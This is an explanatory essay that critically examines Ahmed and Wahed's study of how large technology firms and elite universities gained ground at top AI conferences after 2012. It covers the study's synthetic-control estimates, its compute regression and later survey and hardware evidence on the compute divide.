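# Ahmed and Wahed's "The De-democratization of AI" and the compute divide

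## What did Ahmed and Wahed ask, and what did they count?

"The De-democratization of AI" is a 2020 study by Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed of who publishes artificial intelligence (AI) research. They counted papers at leading computer science conferences over twenty years. They argued that since 2012 large technology firms and elite universities had increased their presence at the AI conferences, while the presence of lower-ranked universities had shrunk. They attributed the shift partly to unequal access to computing power ("compute"), which they called the "compute divide".

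Ahmed was then a doctoral student at the Ivey Business School of Western University in Canada. Wahed was at Virginia Tech, where the Sanghani Center (2021), a research centre at the university, profiled Wahed a year later as a PhD student in computer science who was still working on the paper with Ahmed. The two posted it on the preprint server arXiv in October 2020 and presented it that month to the Strategic Management Society, a business research conference, according to VentureBeat's *AI research finds a compute divide concentrates power and accelerates inequality*. A news item from the same period, Axios' *Inequality grows in AI research*, described it as a working paper, and it seems to have stayed one. Ahmed used the same dataset for one of the two essays in a 2021 dissertation, and later retitled the paper "Complementary Assets Enhancing Technological Discontinuity", with the journal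 Management Science as the target, but no journal version appears to exist. (Ahmed and Wahed did publish in Science in 2023, with Neil Thompson. That article, "The growing influence of industry in AI research", is a different paper.)

Ahmed and Wahed wanted to know when companies began publishing more AI research, which firms and universities were involved, and whether the cost of computing was a factor. The trend looked odd to business researchers because innovation scholars had found that large companies had retreated from published science over about three decades, with universities writing a growing share of the papers and companies filing the patents.

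### The ImageNet shock

Ahmed and Wahed start with a contest. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, which are programs whose behavior depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the network gets its examples right. Each step is simple arithmetic, but training requires so much of it that ordinary processors were too slow for a long time. Graphics chips (GPUs), which manufacturers developed to draw images on screens, can do many of these small calculations at once.

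In the ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, research teams wrote programs to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody entered a deep learning system in the first two years, and the best error rate was 25.8%. In 2012 one team did, and won with an error rate of 16.4%, about ten points better than the runner-up. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described the winning entry, now known as AlexNet, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It was a network with 60 million parameters, which they had trained on 1.2 million images using GPUs to speed up the work. All three were at the University of Toronto, so the event that Ahmed and Wahed connect with the rise of corporate AI research came from a university. Krizhevsky later told Quartz that companies' acquisition offers had begun to arrive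 within weeks.

The field changed quickly. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the contest's organizers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, called 2012 a turning point and reported that the vast majority of the 2013 entries used the same type of network. Ahmed and Wahed accordingly divide the history of AI into an era up to about 2012, when researchers trained their systems on general-purpose hardware, and an era since then that has depended on specialized chips.

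Ahmed and Wahed treat the 2012 result as a natural experiment, so it matters whether the result was a surprise. If firms and universities did not foresee the need for GPUs, they could not have rearranged their research in advance, and we can learn something about cause by comparing AI conferences with other computer science conferences before and after 2012. There is good evidence that the result was a surprise. One of the organizers called it unexpected, and LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, three of the pioneers of deep learning, later wrote that mainstream computer vision had "largely forsaken" this kind of network until then.

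But some specialists had seen it coming. Schmidhuber's *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013), a timeline by another pioneer of the field, reports that GPU-trained networks were already beating humans at recognizing traffic signs in a 2011 competition, and that his own team won eight international pattern recognition contests between 2009 and 2012. Ahmed and Wahed quote a 2009 paper by Raina and colleagues on how slow deep learning was, and that paper was about using graphics processors to speed it up. In 2012 the new element seems to have been success on a large public benchmark that the whole field was watching. That is probably enough for the study's purposes, since the question is whether hundreds of organizations had adjusted beforehand, and a few laboratories that did so would not change the totals much.

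### Why costlier equipment should widen the gap

Ahmed and Wahed treat research output as a function of five inputs: knowledge, skills, materials, equipment and effort. Deep learning made some of these inputs, above all compute and large datasets, far more important and more expensive. Other things being equal, organizations that already have compute and data, or the money to buy them, should then produce more research than those that don't. In *How Economics Shapes Science* (2012), the economist Paula Stephan had written that expensive equipment can widen the distance between haves and have-nots in science generally. Ahmed and Wahed believed they were the first to find evidence of this in a scientific field.

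Earlier studies had mostly looked at falling costs. In the best known, *Restructuring Research*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2008) studied Bitnet, an early computer network that linked universities before the internet. Using publications in seven top engineering journals, they found that medium-ranked universities gained the most from joining, largely because their researchers began to collaborate more with colleagues at top-ranked ones. Ahmed and Wahed apply this reasoning to rising costs, arguing that if cheaper communication helped medium-ranked universities, more expensive equipment should hurt them.

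That does not necessarily follow. The Bitnet result came from collaboration, and a researcher without GPUs can in principle also collaborate with someone who has them. Whether the prediction holds depends on whom GPU owners choose to work with. The theory also combines compute, data and talent, and large firms have plenty of all three, so any of them could explain a widening gap in published papers about equally well.

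Ahmed and Wahed take the term "democratize" from research on innovation, where researchers say access to data democratizes science when it lets people in more places study a wider range of topics. They use "de-democratize" to mean that a field's knowledge production becomes concentrated in fewer organizations. They collected no data on whether the public can use AI products, which is a separate question.

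Ahmed and Wahed argue that it matters who writes AI papers, partly because of bias. They cite a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues in which speech recognition systems from major technology companies made more errors with African American speakers than with white ones, and they argue that research groups with a narrower range of backgrounds are less likely to notice such failures. Their evidence suggests that the groups writing a growing share of papers draw from a narrow range of backgrounds. Women made up 10% of Google's AI research staff and 15% of Facebook's, and elite American universities are less racially diverse than lower-ranked ones and tend to admit students from wealthy families. Ahmed told Axios, "We're seeing less diversity over time."

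The other reason is the direction of research, where the evidence they cite is more mixed. One study found that ties to industry encourage scientists to do speculative, exploratory work, while another found that industry money pushes them towards applied work. Ahmed and Wahed also acknowledge that a division of labor between companies and universities might make both more productive. They did not test any of these links themselves. Their data show who publishes, and they rely on other people's research to connect that to what gets studied or how fair the resulting systems are.

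### Which papers, and whose

In most sciences a count like this would use journals, but computer scientists send their important results to conferences. Freyne, Coyle and colleagues (2010) explain why in *Relative Status of Journal and Conference Publications in Computer Science*. Authors submit full papers, three to five outside reviewers read each one, and some leading conferences reject as many as 90% of submissions. Publication often takes less than half as long as at a journal, which matters in a fast-moving field. In a comparison of 8,764 papers, Freyne and colleagues found that those at leading conferences drew about as many citations as papers in mid-ranking journals. Publishing at one of these conferences therefore matters more to a computer scientist's career than a conference talk does to a biologist's.

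Ahmed and Wahed took their list of conferences from csrankings.org, a website that an academic computer scientist set up to rank university departments and which lists only the most prestigious venues in each area. The raw collection had 63 conferences and 175,491 papers from 2000 to 2019. They dropped any year in which a conference had fewer than 25 papers, since the proceedings were probably incomplete, and they left out NAACL, a language-processing conference with too short a record before 2012. That left 171,394 papers from 57 conferences. (Axios reported that the papers dated from 2012 onwards. The earlier years are essential, because without them there would be nothing to compare the later ones with.)

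Ten of the 57 are the AI conferences:

- AAAI and IJCAI, which cover AI in general
- NeurIPS, ICML and KDD, for machine learning and data mining
- CVPR, ICCV and ECCV, for computer vision
- ACL and EMNLP, for language processing

The other 47 conferences cover the rest of computer science, from cryptography to operating systems, and serve as the comparison. Ahmed and Wahed describe them as unaffected by deep learning. This is slightly overstated, because the 47 include three robotics conferences and two on the web and information retrieval, fields where neural networks also spread during the 2010s.

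The count also leaves out work published outside the top venues. If a university's researchers move from ICML to a less prestigious conference, the university disappears from the data, even though they may be writing as many papers as before. European researchers may be especially easy to miss. Freyne and colleagues found that the European counterparts of AAAI and ICML were about equally selective but drew at most half as many citations, and neither counterpart is on Ahmed and Wahed's list. Ahmed and Wahed acknowledge that they cover only top venues, but reply that the field's agenda is often decided there.

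Ahmed and Wahed identified authors' employers using Scopus, a publication database that keeps all of an author's affiliations. This is useful in AI, where well-known researchers often hold university and company posts at the same time. They then sorted the employers into groups. Universities were grouped by their place in the 2018 QS World University Rankings, with ranks 1–50 as elite, 201–300 as mid-tier and 301–500 as lower-tier. These rankings cover whole universities, not computer science departments, and even the lower-tier universities are among the top 500 in the world. Universities ranked below 500 are in none of the ranked groups.

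"The De-democratization of AI" defines "large technology firms" as the 46 technology companies on the 2018 Fortune Global 500, a list of the world's biggest companies by revenue. The group contains Google (including DeepMind and Waymo), Microsoft and Facebook, but also the appliance maker Midea and the electronics assembler Pegatron. Nvidia, Baidu, Uber and SenseTime are all active in AI research but had too little revenue to make the list, so they are counted among the other firms.

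The averages below are for all 57 conferences, AI and non-AI together.

| Group | Papers per conference per year |
|---|---|
| All papers | 189 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 67 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | 35 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | 32 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 20 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 22 |
| All firms | 42 |
| Large technology firms | 23 |
| Other Fortune Global 500 firms | 6 |
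| Firms outside the Fortune list | 14 |

The five university rows and the row for all firms add up to 218, more than the 189 papers, because a paper counts once for every group that has at least one author on it. For example, a paper might have one author at Google, one at Nvidia, two at different top-50 universities and one at a university ranked 400th. It would add one to each of the counts for large technology firms, firms outside the Fortune list, all firms, elite universities and lower-tier universities. The two authors at top-50 universities together add one to the elite count, just as the single author at the 400th-ranked university adds one to the lower-tier count.

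One paper can count toward more than one group, so these numbers can overlap. If firms gain thirty papers a year at some conference and elite universities also gain thirty, they may be the same thirty papers. A gain for one group also doesn't have to reduce another's total, because a firm and a lower-tier university can write a paper together. This matters when Ahmed and Wahed write of one group "crowding out" another.

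They also separately counted papers from American institutions that serve Black and Hispanic students. Of 55 historically Black colleges and universities, 24 had at least one paper at the ten AI conferences between 2000 and 2019, and together they had 260. Of 278 Hispanic-serving institutions, 49 had at least one, and together they had 2,913. Microsoft had 3,302, more than both groups combined.

These totals cover the whole period, so they show how small the presence of these institutions was, but not whether deep learning made it smaller. South Carolina State University, a small institution, accounts for a surprising 157 of the 260 papers, which leaves 103 over twenty years for all the other historically Black institutions. Some of the 157 may belong to the much larger University of South Carolina, though this is only a guess. Ahmed and Wahed first labeled employers by approximate text matching,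 then checked by hand the ones the software had failed to classify, so an incorrect match could have gone unnoticed.

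## What did the study find, and how firm are the estimates?

Ahmed and Wahed estimate that after 2012, large technology firms published about 44 more papers per AI conference per year than they would have without the ImageNet shock. Elite universities published about 40 more, and universities ranked 201–300 published about 14 fewer. Each number is the gap between a count of real papers and a statistical model's prediction, so its reliability depends on how the model makes that prediction.

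### Building the counterfactual

Researchers usually study a shock like this with difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change from before the shock to after it. Suppose companies went from 20 to 70 papers a year at AI conferences, and from 15 to 20 at other conferences (these numbers are invented). The AI conferences gained 50 papers and the others gained 5, so a researcher would attribute the difference of 45 to the shock. This only works if both sets of conferences would have gained the same amount without the shock, an assumption known as parallel trends. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the two groups moved in parallel before the shock. Ahmed and Wahed plotted companies' share of papers at both sets of conferences and concluded that they could not confirm the assumption.

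Ahmed and Wahed used generalized synthetic control, which Xu (2017) proposed in *Generalized Synthetic Control Method* for cases where parallel trends probably fail. In the original synthetic control method, a researcher compares one affected unit with a weighted average of unaffected ones, choosing the weights so that the average tracks the affected unit's history before the shock. Xu's version handles many affected units at once and first reduces the histories of the unaffected units to a few shared patterns. Here the affected units are the ten AI conferences and the unaffected ones are the other 47.

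The model for the number of papers from one group, such as large technology firms, is:

Yᵢₜ = δᵢₜθᵢₜ + xᵢₜ′β + λᵢ′fₜ + αᵢ + ηₜ + εᵢₜ

- Yᵢₜ is the group's number of papers at conference i in year t.
- δᵢₜ is a switch, equal to 1 for AI conferences from 2012 on and 0 otherwise, and θᵢₜ is the effect of the shock on that conference in that year.
- xᵢₜ is the conference's total number of papers that year, and β is how many papers the group typically gains for each extra paper at the conference.
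- fₜ stands for patterns over time that all the conferences share, called factors, and λᵢ is how strongly conference i responds to each of them. A recession that cut corporate research everywhere, but hit some fields harder than others, would be one example.
- αᵢ is a constant for each conference, ηₜ is a constant for each year, and εᵢₜ is whatever is left over.

The software first fits the model to only the 47 control conferences, which gives β, the factors and the year constants. It then finds the responses λᵢ that best fit each AI conference's record before 2012. The constant αᵢ comes from the same years and is the average of what remains after subtracting the year and covariate effects, as explained in *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026), a guide to these methods. Finally, the software combines these estimates with the AI conference's actual size in each year from 2012 onwards to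 predict how many papers the group would have had without the shock.

If large technology firms had 90 papers at an AI conference in 2015 and the model predicted 50, the effect for that conference and year would be 40 papers. The average effect is the mean of these gaps across the AI conferences and the years since 2012. The software chooses the number of factors by repeatedly leaving out one year from before the shock and checking which version of the model predicts that year best.

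Xu advises caution with fewer than 40 control units or fewer than ten periods before the shock. The study has enough controls, but three of its ten AI conferences (ICCV, ECCV and IJCAI) met only every second year before 2012. Each has at most six earlier meetings, which give little information for estimating how a conference responds to several factors.

### Who gained and who lost

These are the main estimates, in papers per AI conference per year. The standard error measures the uncertainty in each estimate. As a rough rule, an estimate less than two standard errors from zero could easily be due to chance.

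| Group | Average effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | +46.6 | 5.9 |
| Large technology firms | +44.5 | 2.2 |
| Other Fortune Global 500 firms | −0.9 | 2.1 |
| Firms outside the Fortune list | +16.1 | 1.3 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | 4.5 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 | 6.7 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 | 5.6 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | 5.1 |
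| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | 1.5 |

The gain for companies is concentrated in a few large firms. When Ahmed and Wahed removed ten of the largest technology firms, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook, the effect for all firms fell from 46.6 to 19.9. They found no clear change for historically Black colleges and universities, perhaps because these institutions had so few papers to begin with.

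The gain is also concentrated in the later years. For large technology firms, the gap was close to zero before 2012, stayed small until about 2014 and reached around 180 papers per conference in 2019. Averaged over eight years, those 180 papers contribute 22.5 to the average of 44.5, or about half. An average for 2012–2016 would have been much smaller.

Most of the companies' additional papers had university coauthors. Papers by company authors alone rose by 8.2 per conference per year relative to the counterfactual, while joint company-university papers rose by 41.4. Elite universities coauthored 26.2 of the additional joint papers, and lower-tier universities (ranked 301–500) coauthored 4.1. So roughly two-thirds of the elite universities' gain of 40.2 papers also counts towards the companies' gain.

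Ahmed and Wahed emphasize that the increase in joint papers was six times as large for elite universities as for lower-tier ones. But companies already favored elite partners, and the shock seems to have strengthened that preference. Across all 57 conferences and all twenty years, companies averaged 13.5 papers a year with elite universities and 3.4 with lower-tier ones, a ratio of about four to one.

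Lower-tier universities gained joint papers with companies, but their total was 5.6 papers below the counterfactual. If both estimates are accurate, their papers without a company coauthor fell short by nearly ten.

### What "crowding out" means here

Ahmed and Wahed write that firms and elite universities are "crowding out" mid-tier and lower-tier universities. Their estimates show that those universities published fewer papers than the model predicts for a conference of the same size. The AI conferences grew enormously, so these universities could fall short of the prediction without publishing fewer AI papers than they used to.

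In the model for mid-tier universities (ranked 201–300), for example, β is 0.126, meaning that a conference typically has about 126 more papers from these universities for every 1,000 it adds. If an AI conference grew by 1,000 papers and everything else in the model stayed the same, mid-tier universities would gain about 112 papers, which is the expected 126 minus the 14 that the study attributes to the shock. At a non-AI conference with the same growth, they would gain the full 126.

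The term "crowding out" suggests that a department can no longer take part in the field, but a department can publish more papers every year and have a smaller share of a much larger total. If influence depends on share, that is still a real loss of influence over the field.

### The checks

In the main analysis, a paper counts fully for every group with an author on it. Ahmed and Wahed therefore repeated the analysis with fractional counting, which gives each paper one point, divides it equally among the authors, and divides each author's share equally among that author's employers. Their example is Yann LeCun, who worked at both New York University and Facebook. If he writes a paper with one coauthor at Google, New York University (in the 51–100 group) and Facebook each get a quarter of the point and Google gets half, so large technology firms get three-quarters in total.

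With this count, the gains shrink by about half, to 26.0 papers per conference per year for all firms and 22.1 for large technology firms. The losses, however, extend to every university group below the top 50. The table compares these results with the main ones and with those from two other university rankings. An asterisk marks estimates not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| University rank | Main estimate | Fractional counting | US News 2018 ranking | QS 2011 ranking |
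|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 | +19.0 | +36.9 |
| 51–100 | +4.2* | −6.1 | +6.4 | −6.1* |
| 101–200 | −0.1* | −6.2 | −7.1* | −5.1* |
| 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 | −14.9 | −13.9 |
| 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −4.2* | −6.4 |

Fractional counting is the better test of crowding out, because one group's share of a paper can grow only if another group's share shrinks. It suggests that universities ranked 51–200 appeared on about as many papers as predicted but contributed a smaller share of the authorship. The gains for firms and elite universities add up to about 44 papers, and the losses in the table add up to about 31. If the estimates are right, the other 13 came from groups not in the table, such as government laboratories and universities below the top 500.

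An appendix table gives reason for caution about the standard errors. Its title doesn't match its contents, but it seems to repeat the fractional analysis with the US News university ranking. Changing the ranking can't change how many papers companies wrote, and the estimated effect for all firms is almost the same, at 25.7. But its standard error rises from 8.0 to 19.6, so the effect is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The standard error for large technology firms barely changes.

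Success in deep learning might have lifted some universities in the 2018 rankings, in which case grouping universities by those rankings would partly sort them by the outcome being studied. The 2011 ranking avoids this problem because it predates the shock, and it gives similar results. The loss for universities ranked 201–300 changes very little across all four versions. The gain for elite universities varies much more with the choice of ranking and falls by half with US News.

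Ahmed and Wahed also ran placebo tests, in which a sound method should find no effect. In one, they treated two software engineering conferences, ICSE and FSE, as if the ImageNet shock had affected them. Large technology firms' publishing there stayed close to the predicted level after 2012. They report similar results for other non-AI fields but don't show them.

In the other test, Ahmed and Wahed moved the shock to 2009, three years too early, and looked for an effect at the AI conferences before the real shock. They found no statistically significant effect (p = 0.342), and report similar results with false dates two and four years early. The test comes from Liu, Wang and Xu (2021), who warn in *A Practical Guide to Counterfactual Estimators* that when there are few observations, failing to find an effect does not show that there is none. They recommend adding an equivalence test, which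 checks whether the false effect falls within a range the researcher has chosen as small enough to ignore, but Ahmed and Wahed report only the ordinary p-value.

Ahmed and Wahed show both placebo tests only for large technology firms, which have the largest estimated effect. The tests were needed more for groups with smaller effects, because a spurious gap of ten papers would be less than a quarter of the firms' 44.5 but most of the mid-tier universities' 14.3.

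### Problems with the comparison group

The method requires that deep learning did not affect the 47 control conferences. In one place Ahmed and Wahed claim only that it did not affect them much, but even that is doubtful for some of them. *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* (2018) reports that deep learning was the most frequent keyword among papers submitted in 2018 to ICRA, one of the robotics controls, and appeared on over 10% of them. Mitra and Craswell's *Neural Models for Information Retrieval* (2017) found, based on paper titles, that the share of papers on neural methods at SIGIR, the information retrieval conference, rose from 1% in 2014 to 21% in 2017. The controls also include a leading conference in graphics, a field close to computer vision.

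Deep learning also spread beyond these few fields. *Deep learning, deep change?* (2018) sorted about 130,000 computer science preprints by topic and found that deep learning's share had grown since 2012 in nearly every subject, most strongly in AI and computer vision.

This problem probably makes the study's estimates too small. If deep learning also drew companies to robotics conferences, the counterfactual already includes some of deep learning's effect, and subtracting the counterfactual removes that part from the estimate. For the same reason, the study probably also underestimates how much ground some universities lost.

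Movement between fields biases the estimates in the opposite direction, upward. If a company moves its database researchers into machine learning, it publishes more at AI conferences and less at the control conferences, so the comparison counts the move twice. Liu and colleagues state that their framework assumes no interference of this kind between units. Ahmed and Wahed concede that it may make their estimates for firms in the later years too high. They reply that companies have been cutting back on published research overall, so more publishing in AI goes against the trend. This reply is weak, because a company with a shrinking research budget has more reason to move people from one field to another.

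However, a shift of company papers from the control fields to AI would have a limited effect on the estimate, because there are 47 control conferences and only ten AI ones. Moving ten papers to each AI conference would take only about two from each control. In a simple comparison of averages, the measured gain would be only about a fifth too large even if every additional company paper had come from the control fields. Ahmed and Wahed's graphs also show companies' share of papers holding fairly steady at most non-AI conferences, which suggests no mass departure.

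### The trouble with controlling for size

The most serious problem, at least for the claim about crowding out, is that the model includes conference size. AI conferences grew partly because of deep learning, so their size is itself a result of the shock. Yet the software uses each conference's actual size when it predicts what would have happened without the shock. The counterfactual therefore assumes that deep learning never took off but the AI conferences grew just as large anyway.

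The estimates leave out any papers companies gained simply because the conferences expanded, so the full effect of the shock on their output is probably larger than 44.5 papers. For mid-tier universities, counting the papers gained this way could turn the estimated loss into a gain. They gain 0.126 papers for each additional conference paper, so growth of about 114 papers is enough to make up for the loss of 14.3. Deep learning seems likely to have added more than that to a typical AI conference, so overall it may have given mid-tier universities more papers there.

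Controlling for size is reasonable if the aim is to study who makes up a conference of a given size. But then the result depends on the right value of β, the coefficient on size, which the software estimates from the control conferences alone. The average conference in the data has 189 papers and the largest has 1,648. Few non-AI conferences are nearly that large. The main exceptions are probably the big robotics meetings, which adopted deep learning themselves.

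Xu warns that the method will produce a counterfactual even when it has to extrapolate beyond the control group, and recommends plotting how strongly the affected and unaffected units respond to the factors to see whether the two groups overlap. Ahmed and Wahed did not publish such a plot. Using numbers of papers as the outcome raises a related problem. Liu and colleagues note that assumptions may hold for counts but fail for their logarithms, or the reverse, which matters when some conferences are dozens of times larger than others.

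A small error in β could erase the mid-tier loss. If the true value were 0.112 instead of 0.126, the prediction for a conference that had grown by 1,000 papers would fall by 14 papers. The placebo tests do little to rule out such an error, because software engineering conferences did not grow the way AI conferences did, and the false-date test covers years before most of the AI conferences' growth.

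For large technology firms, β is 0.069, and it would have to be wrong by more than half to produce a gap of 44.5 in the same way. Ahmed and Wahed's graphs also show the companies' gain without relying on a model. Companies had similar average shares of papers at AI and non-AI conferences before 2012, and afterwards their share rose at all ten AI conferences. Ahmed and Wahed published no equivalent graph of mid-tier universities' share of all AI conference papers, which would have been the simplest check on the claim about crowding out.

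### Slips in the text

Some of the paper's comparisons make the effects look larger than they are. Ahmed and Wahed compare the additional 44 papers with the average of 23 papers a year that large technology firms publish per conference. But that average covers all 57 conferences and all twenty years, including small meetings on cryptography and operating systems in the early 2000s. The 44 should be compared with the counterfactual for AI conferences after 2012. Their statement that lower-tier universities publish 25% fewer papers than the counterfactual has the same problem, since they seem to have divided the shortfall of 5.6 by the all-conference average of 22. They also multiply the 44 by eight to get 350 additional papers per conference since the shock, but ICCV and ECCV each met only four times in those eight years.

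Ahmed and Wahed write in the results section that universities ranked 201–300 publish 8 fewer papers than the counterfactual, but the accompanying table gives 14.3. The introduction also gives 14, so the 8 may be left over from an earlier draft. They also describe the elite gain under the 2011 ranking, 36.9, as much higher than their 2018 estimates, although the main 2018 estimate is higher, at 40.2.

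## Was computing power the reason?

The evidence that deep learning changed who publishes at the top AI conferences is fairly strong, at least for large technology firms. Showing that compute was the reason requires separate evidence, because the ImageNet shock made several things besides compute more valuable at the same time.

Access to skilled people was another factor. Ahmed and Wahed point out that researchers did not fully understand why deep learning worked, so the field depended on people with formal training or years of practice, and companies paid very high salaries to hire them. By one count they cite, large firms hired 180 faculty members away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Companies also owned large private datasets, and they had a reason to do more research whatever chips cost, because they hoped to sell AI products. A university that lost its only deep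 learning professor to Google would probably have published less even with free GPUs.

The timing fits the compute explanation. In *AI and compute* (2018), OpenAI's analysis of the largest training runs, most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs (AlexNet used two for less than a week). Large-scale results used 10 to 100 GPUs between 2014 and 2016, and specialized chips raised the limits again after that. The number of additional papers from companies followed a similar path, staying small until about 2014 and rising steeply in the last few years. But corporate hiring and investment in AI were also growing in those years, so the timing fits those explanations about as well.

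### A regression that depends on one year

Ahmed and Wahed ran two tests to link the change to compute. The more formal one is a regression on a yearly series taken from OpenAI. The unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is a million billion operations per second for a whole day. The model is:

Papersᵢₜ = αᵢ + β₁Sizeᵢₜ + β₂(Computeₜ × Shockᵢₜ) + β₃Shockᵢₜ + β₄Computeₜ + εᵢₜ

The conference constant αᵢ, the conference's size and the switch for the shock are the same as in the main model. The coefficient of interest is β₂, the number of additional papers a group has at an AI conference for each additional petaflop/s-day in that year's figure. For all firms it is 0.0007. One standard deviation of the compute series is about 41,700, and 0.0007 × 41,700 is about 29, so Ahmed and Wahed conclude that an increase of that size would give companies 29 more papers per conference per year. The same calculation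 for every group gives:

| Group | β₂ | Papers per standard deviation of compute |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 0.0007 | +29 |
| Large technology firms | 0.0007 | +29 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 0.0001 | +4 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | −0.0003 | −13 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.0001 | −4 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −0.0001 | −4 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −0.0001 | −4 |

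The coefficients have only one significant digit, so a 4 in the table could be anything from about 2 to 6. Ahmed and Wahed describe the effect for universities ranked 51–100 as positive and significant, but the coefficient in their table is negative, and larger than the one for universities ranked far lower.

A bigger problem is that one year accounts for most of the compute series. The series has a mean of 10,981 over twenty years, so its total is about 219,600. The 2019 figure is 186,000, or 85% of that total. The other nineteen years add up to about 33,600, which is less than one standard deviation. The "one standard deviation increase" therefore happened only once in the data, between 2018 and 2019.

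For most of the period, the regression attributes almost no papers to compute. OpenAI put large-scale results from 2014 to 2016 at no more than 10 petaflop/s-days, which at the regression's coefficient of 0.0007 papers per petaflop/s-day comes to less than a hundredth of a paper. For 2019, the same coefficient gives 130 papers. The regression therefore mostly reflects the large number of papers companies had at AI conferences in 2019. Anything else that was unusually high that year, such as the number of AI researchers at Google, would fit about as well. Ahmed and Wahed write that they put the data on a log scale, which would have spread the weight over all the years, but a standard deviation of 41,700 is only possible with the raw numbers.

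The 2019 figure is also an extrapolation. OpenAI published the analysis in May 2018, with a chart that ended at DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero and an axis that stopped at 10,000. Compute in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months, and 186,000 is roughly where that trend would have led, but it didn't continue. A later blog post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, estimated that compute in the largest runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021. The compute figure for 2019, the year that dominates the regression, is therefore probably far above that of any actual run.

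Unlike the main analysis, this regression has no constant for each year, so it doesn't fully control for changes that affected all of computer science. Ahmed and Wahed could have added these constants, since β₂ depends on differences between AI and other conferences within a year. But they would not have separated the effect of compute from the effects of everything else that was changing at AI conferences.

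Even a perfect series of this kind could not measure a compute divide, because it has one number per year for the whole world, so Google and a university ranked 400th get the same value. Ahmed and Wahed acknowledge in a footnote that the series is a proxy and that not every organization has access to that much compute. A test would need data on each organization's own compute. It could, for example, compare universities that bought a GPU cluster with similar universities that didn't, to see whether the buyers lost less ground.

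### What the abstracts show

The other test compares the words in different groups' abstracts. Ahmed and Wahed scored words with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives a high score to a word that is common in one document but rare in the collection. Suppose "GPU" appears twice in a 200-word abstract, a frequency of 0.01. If one abstract in 100 contains the word, its rarity is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6, and its score in that abstract is 0.01 × 4.6, or 0.046. A word that appears in every abstract scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

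Ahmed and Wahed compared the abstracts of AAAI papers from 2012 to 2018 by large technology firms, elite universities and lower-tier universities. For each group, they added up each word's scores and divided by the total for all words. Firms scored highest on deep learning terms such as "convolutional neural network". Firms and elite universities scored higher on "GPU" than lower-tier universities did. Lower-tier universities scored higher on older methods, such as support vector machines, and on "computational cost" and "computational complexity". The results for NeurIPS were similar.

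A shortage of GPUs at lower-tier universities could explain this pattern, but so could professors having trained in older methods, or the best deep learning students having left for Google. The scores describe which topics people wrote about, but not why they chose them. Ahmed and Wahed also pooled the years from 2012 onwards when they compared the groups, so we can't tell whether the groups already differed before the shock.

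Another of Ahmed and Wahed's graphs fits poorly with the compute explanation. They used keywords to identify the deep learning papers at the ten AI conferences and plotted each group's share of them. Companies' share rose, but most other groups' shares stayed fairly stable. If a shortage of GPUs was pushing lower-ranked universities out, their share should have fallen most among these papers. The graph doesn't use fractional counting, so it doesn't rule out a smaller role for these universities.

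### Asking the researchers

In 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked AI researchers directly, in a survey, what was holding them back. Musser, Gelles and colleagues (2023) published the first report on the survey, and Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) presented the results at AAAI in *Resource Democratization*. The survey received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. About two-thirds of those who finished it worked in academia and most of the rest in industry.

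The survey results are the main evidence against the compute explanation. Asked about the project that had contributed most to their field, 90% of respondents rated specialized knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success. Only 52% said the same of large amounts of compute, and 51% said so of unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% would hire people first and about a fifth would buy compute first. Respondents also reported dropping projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute.

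More surprisingly, Gelles and colleagues found no meaningful difference between academics and industry researchers in the GPU-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran) used for their most compute-intensive project, although academics had spent much less money on compute. This is probably partly because 82% of academics used machines at their own institution, compared with 52% of industry researchers, and some may have entered a cost of zero for hardware the university had already paid for. Cloud companies also give academics discounts. However, a cheaper, slower GPU does less computation in an hour than a fast one, and the survey did not adjust for this.

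Compute was still a constraint for many respondents. About 76% had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they lacked compute, though 43% had never rejected one for that reason. Academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their needs had grown faster than their access. Heavy users worried more about future access, and academics among the heaviest users worried most. But according to CSET, most academics did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for industry.

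I think this counts less against Ahmed and Wahed than it seems to, because of who answered the survey. Gelles and colleagues drew most of their sample from people with US affiliations who had published at 20 leading AI venues between 2016 and 2021. People already kept out of those venues by a lack of compute were unlikely to be on the list. The full list had about 31,000 names, and fewer than 2% of those people responded. The survey compared academia with industry, but "The De-democratization of AI" also describes a divide between elite and lower-ranked universities. CSET released the questionnaire and the analysis scripts but not the individual responses, so nobody outside CSET can redo the comparison by university rank.

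People also adapt to the compute they have. One respondent wrote of "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". That person might never reject a project for lack of compute, even though compute has shaped their research. The survey also took place in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out and large language models became the focus of much of the field.

### Who has the hardware

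Data on actual hardware point to a wider gap. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) compared the hardware reported in NeurIPS 2021 papers. On average, teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did, and around 30% of industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team. The sample size is unclear because a caption gives 2,333 papers, which may be the whole conference, while the methods section describes a random sample of 519, with training compute estimated for 109 models.

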